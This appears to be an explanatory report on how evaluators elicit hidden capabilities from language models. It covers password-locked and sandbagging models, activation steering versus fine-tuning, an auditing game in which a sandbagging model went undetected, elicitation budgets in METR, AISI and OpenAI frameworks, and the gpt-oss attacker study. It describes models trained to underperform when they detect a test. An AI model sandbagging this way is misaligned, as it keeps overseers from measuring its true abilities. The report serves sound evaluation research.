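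Hofstätter and colleagues compared several elicitation procedures, including prompting, fine-tuning and steering, on models with hidden abilities. Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations as it runs. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, steering failed, and only fine-tuning worked on programming tasks. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

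Le and colleagues dispute the conclusion about steering. They set part of the model's activations to the values found when it answers honestly, instead of adding to the activations. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap in accuracy on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to prepare the method.

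But one member of each pair came from the model running with the password, which Greenblatt and colleagues did not let themselves use. The figure of two to five pairs therefore does not include the effort of finding the password. Le and colleagues say that a few honest examples could replace the password, but they used it to get their result for the eleven models. The locks may also have been fairly weak, because Le and colleagues installed them with only 160 to 240 questions.

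They also tested their method on a model with no password, which had been trained by reinforcement learning to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. The model scored 85% normally and 4% when it detected a test, and the method recovered about 99% of the difference. On the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral but only 44% for Gemma 2 9B. It failed on models with circuit breaking, which diverts a model's activations every time it runs. A procedure that works almost perfectly on eleven models can therefore still miss an ability in another.

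Fine-tuning remains the standard comparison. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted method and sets aside 400 MMLU questions for training and tuning, close to the few hundred that Greenblatt and colleagues needed.

### Auditors with eighty hours

All these researchers knew which models had hidden abilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested auditors who didn't know and had limited time. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging (concealing an ability during an evaluation), and a second team had to identify those two. The auditors had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them. They then had another 80, during which they could train the models on up to 16 demonstrations from a stronger model.

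After the first phase, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. In the second phase, they trained each model repeatedly on a single demonstration of each task they tested. This raised the performance of Cedar, one of the sandbagging models, above the level it reached with its password, and the auditors identified it as sandbagging.

The auditors missed the other one, Oak, which underperformed only on hacking exercises that required tools. They didn't have enough time to set up training for those exercises, and training Oak on other tasks didn't help, presumably because it wasn't holding back on those. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that a single hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The auditors' allowance of 16 demonstrations was therefore more than enough, and they wrongly cleared Oak because they ran out of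 staff time.

Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, which leaves about 22 points to explain. Training may have taught Oak to use the tools better, or fixed ordinary faults that the password didn't affect. The auditors also kept whichever stage of training scored best on the evaluation, so some of the gain may have been luck. Some models that weren't sandbagging improved as well, including one that gained 10 points on difficult science questions. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model could perform should count all of these gains, but they can mislead her if she wants to know whether it was sandbagging.

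### Budgets in frameworks and protocols

By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all planning to use fine-tuning in their evaluations, according to Greenblatt and colleagues. Only some of the documents that guide such tests specify how much fine-tuning to use.

METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an example protocol for testing whether a model could do serious harm by acting on its own. Its separate guidelines (METR, 2024) explain how to elicit a model's abilities for such tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes its approach in a post, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI set a budget for an imaginary attacker in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

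| Source | Budget |
|---|---|
| METR's example protocol | A few million dollars and about a month for a small team, covering the whole evaluation |
| METR's elicitation guidelines | No amount of data, computation or staff time |
| AISI's post | No amount of data, computation or staff time |
| Wallace and colleagues | For example, seven figures in US dollars for computation |
| Taylor and colleagues' auditors, when training was allowed | 16 demonstrations and 80 person-hours |

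METR's protocol also sets a budget for running the model. Each attempt at a task should get computation worth at least twice what a person would be paid to do it. If an engineer would need eight hours at $100 an hour, the model gets at least $1,600 of computation. This budget is separate from fine-tuning, so an evaluator could follow the rule with a model she had barely fine-tuned.

METR's guidelines give a rule for when to stop instead of an amount of training. Evaluators work through a set of practice tasks, find out why the model fails, and fix what they can. They can stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing. They must also fix every "spurious" failure, which is one that a small amount of training data, a better set of tools or a bug fix would easily remove on almost any task.

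This rule includes a distinction between finding an ability and teaching it. If the same piece of text in every prompt would prevent a mistake, such as today's date or an explanation of the tools, METR counts the failure as spurious. If each task needs its own hint, METR counts it as a real limitation. Beth Barnes's restriction on prompts was similar, since it ruled out prompts that would help a human do the task better. METR describes the guidelines as informed guesses and hadn't tested whether its categories hold up in practice. (It suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model.)

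Both METR documents also judge elicitation by what other people could do. The protocol's test is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's score, and the guidelines call for evaluators to declare that they don't think one could. This standard has an advantage over a fixed number of examples, because a careless team could use its 500 examples on a poor training method and still claim to have met its budget. But the standard gets stricter as elicitation methods improve, so a declaration made in good faith may be wrong a year later.

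METR recommends adding a safety margin for later improvements. Its guide to autonomy evaluations gives very rough estimates of how much further elicitation would help. METR warns that its choice of tasks may exaggerate the effect, but also that someone with access to the model's weights could probably achieve much larger gains.

AISI relates its elicitation experiments to the people who might misuse a model, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computation. An experiment with simple prompts represents an amateur, while one with several cooperating copies of the model represents someone with more resources. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have, so the choice of actor could greatly change the result. The post also recommends a pilot study, a suitable baseline and precautions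 against leaking test answers.

### What the companies' frameworks say about elicitation

An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, noted that fine-tuning "may better elicit model capabilities". When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, Fortune (2025) reported criticism from Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, who said the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

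*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage in which the revised framework treats any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on capability. If an evaluator can always raise that bound by trying harder, she still has to decide when to stop. The same commentary describes two levels of testing, with cheap evaluations that OpenAI can run often and rigorous ones that it runs less often. Sandbagging is one of the framework's research categories, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes elicitation techniques for these categories as still under development.

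In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks when it published a separate document on how its practices fit the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California law.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it "can" find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. The definition doesn't specify how much fine-tuning or computation an evaluator may use when testing for this. In August 2026, after preliminary evaluations of Astra, a model it had not yet released, OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out this level. This wording handles the missing budget cautiously, because it doesn't require an evaluator to prove that no procedure would work.

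The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has sections on Risk Reports and on outside reviews of them, including the reviewers' timing and access. It has no separate section on elicitation.

### A million-dollar attacker

OpenAI planned to release the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of language models, which would let anyone fine-tune them. To inform the release decision, Wallace and colleagues studied how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger model in biology and cybersecurity.

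Their attacker has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and money for computation, "e.g., 7 figures USD in GPU hours". This budget is rough, since seven figures could mean anything from one million dollars to just under ten million. But readers can still use it to judge who could afford the training, which they couldn't do if the budget were given only as a number of training examples.

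They also assumed that the attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This sets a sensible upper limit on the evaluator's budget, because someone who could build such a model would gain little from the release.

OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss with their best methods, which most attackers wouldn't have. In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3, an OpenAI model from the same year, on one of the company's tests and lower on the others. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models performed about equally on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

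Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement in biology partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability. Both matter for their purpose, since an attacker with that budget would get both. They didn't try to determine how much of the biology was in the model before fine-tuning.

Wallace and colleagues cared more about how much releasing gpt-oss would add to the risk from models that people could already download. On most of the biology tests, an existing open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training. They gave the other models no extra training, so they probably underestimated how dangerous an attacker could make those models. A fairer comparison would make the added risk from gpt-oss look smaller.

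### One result, two verdicts

Someone who wants to learn facts she doesn't know from a model, unlike an evaluator, has no correct answers to train it on, at least for the questions she cares about. If the training taught the model an answer, that answer can't tell her anything that wasn't in the training material. The same experiment can therefore succeed for the evaluator but fail for her.

Suppose a model judges whether programs contain security flaws. On a test where half the programs are flawed, it gets 55% right. A company's experts then label 400 other programs as flawed or sound, at $30 each, and fine-tune the model on them. It now gets 90% of the test programs right. A control model, whose training was similar but included no text about computer security, gets 88% right after the same fine-tuning.

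An evaluator concludes that the model has the ability because a criminal group could easily pay for the fine-tuning. Labels cost $12,000, and the computation costs little more. The control model did nearly as well, but that doesn't reassure her. If anything, it shows that the danger extends beyond this model.

The company wants to know whether one of its own programs has a kind of flaw that its experts can't recognise. It hoped the model had learned about such flaws in pretraining, but the control model shows that the 400 labels were enough to teach almost everything the test measured. If the model now classifies the company's program as sound, that probably means only that the program doesn't resemble those the experts labelled as flawed. The model may save the experts time by applying their judgement to thousands of programs, but the company has no evidence that it knows about flaws they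 would miss.

The verdicts change if we vary the control model's score and the cost:

| Tested model | Control model | Cost | Can attackers get the ability? | Did the model already have it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | $12,000 | Yes | No evidence that it did |
| 90% | 56% | $12,000 | Yes | Probably |
| 90% | 56% | $50 million | Not the criminal group | Probably |

In the second row, both the evaluator and the company get a positive result, although the company still has to worry that the model is only reporting what experts would say. In the third row, the evaluator can reasonably ignore the ability if she is worried only about criminals with modest budgets. But a government that wanted to know about flaws in its own systems might think it worth spending $50 million.

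### When an evaluator has to care about teaching

An evaluator doesn't need to know whether an ability was there before training, but she does need to know that it works on problems outside the training set. METR's guidelines forbid training a model on solutions to the test tasks, because a model that has memorised the answers may be no use to an attacker with a new problem. Taylor and colleagues saw a mild case of this with noughts and crosses. After training on a single winning game, most models won nearly every time, but their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves from the demonstration.

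She may also want to know what a model would do without any fine-tuning. If the developer keeps the weights secure and customers can only send prompts, they can't elicit a skill that takes $12,000 of fine-tuning. METR gives two reasons to fine-tune such a model anyway: someone might steal the weights, and clever prompting might achieve some of the same gains.

The two uses differ least when a model may be better than every human expert. The evaluator can no longer write good demonstrations, and Greenblatt and colleagues expect fine-tuning to be less reliable here. She can still check the result for some abilities. For example, a program meant to break into a test computer either succeeds or fails, so she can reward success through reinforcement learning, although this may take tens of thousands of attempts and may fail if the model never succeeds in its early attempts. If she can't check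 the result, as with a biological design that nobody can safely test, she is in much the same position as the owner of the SmartVault.
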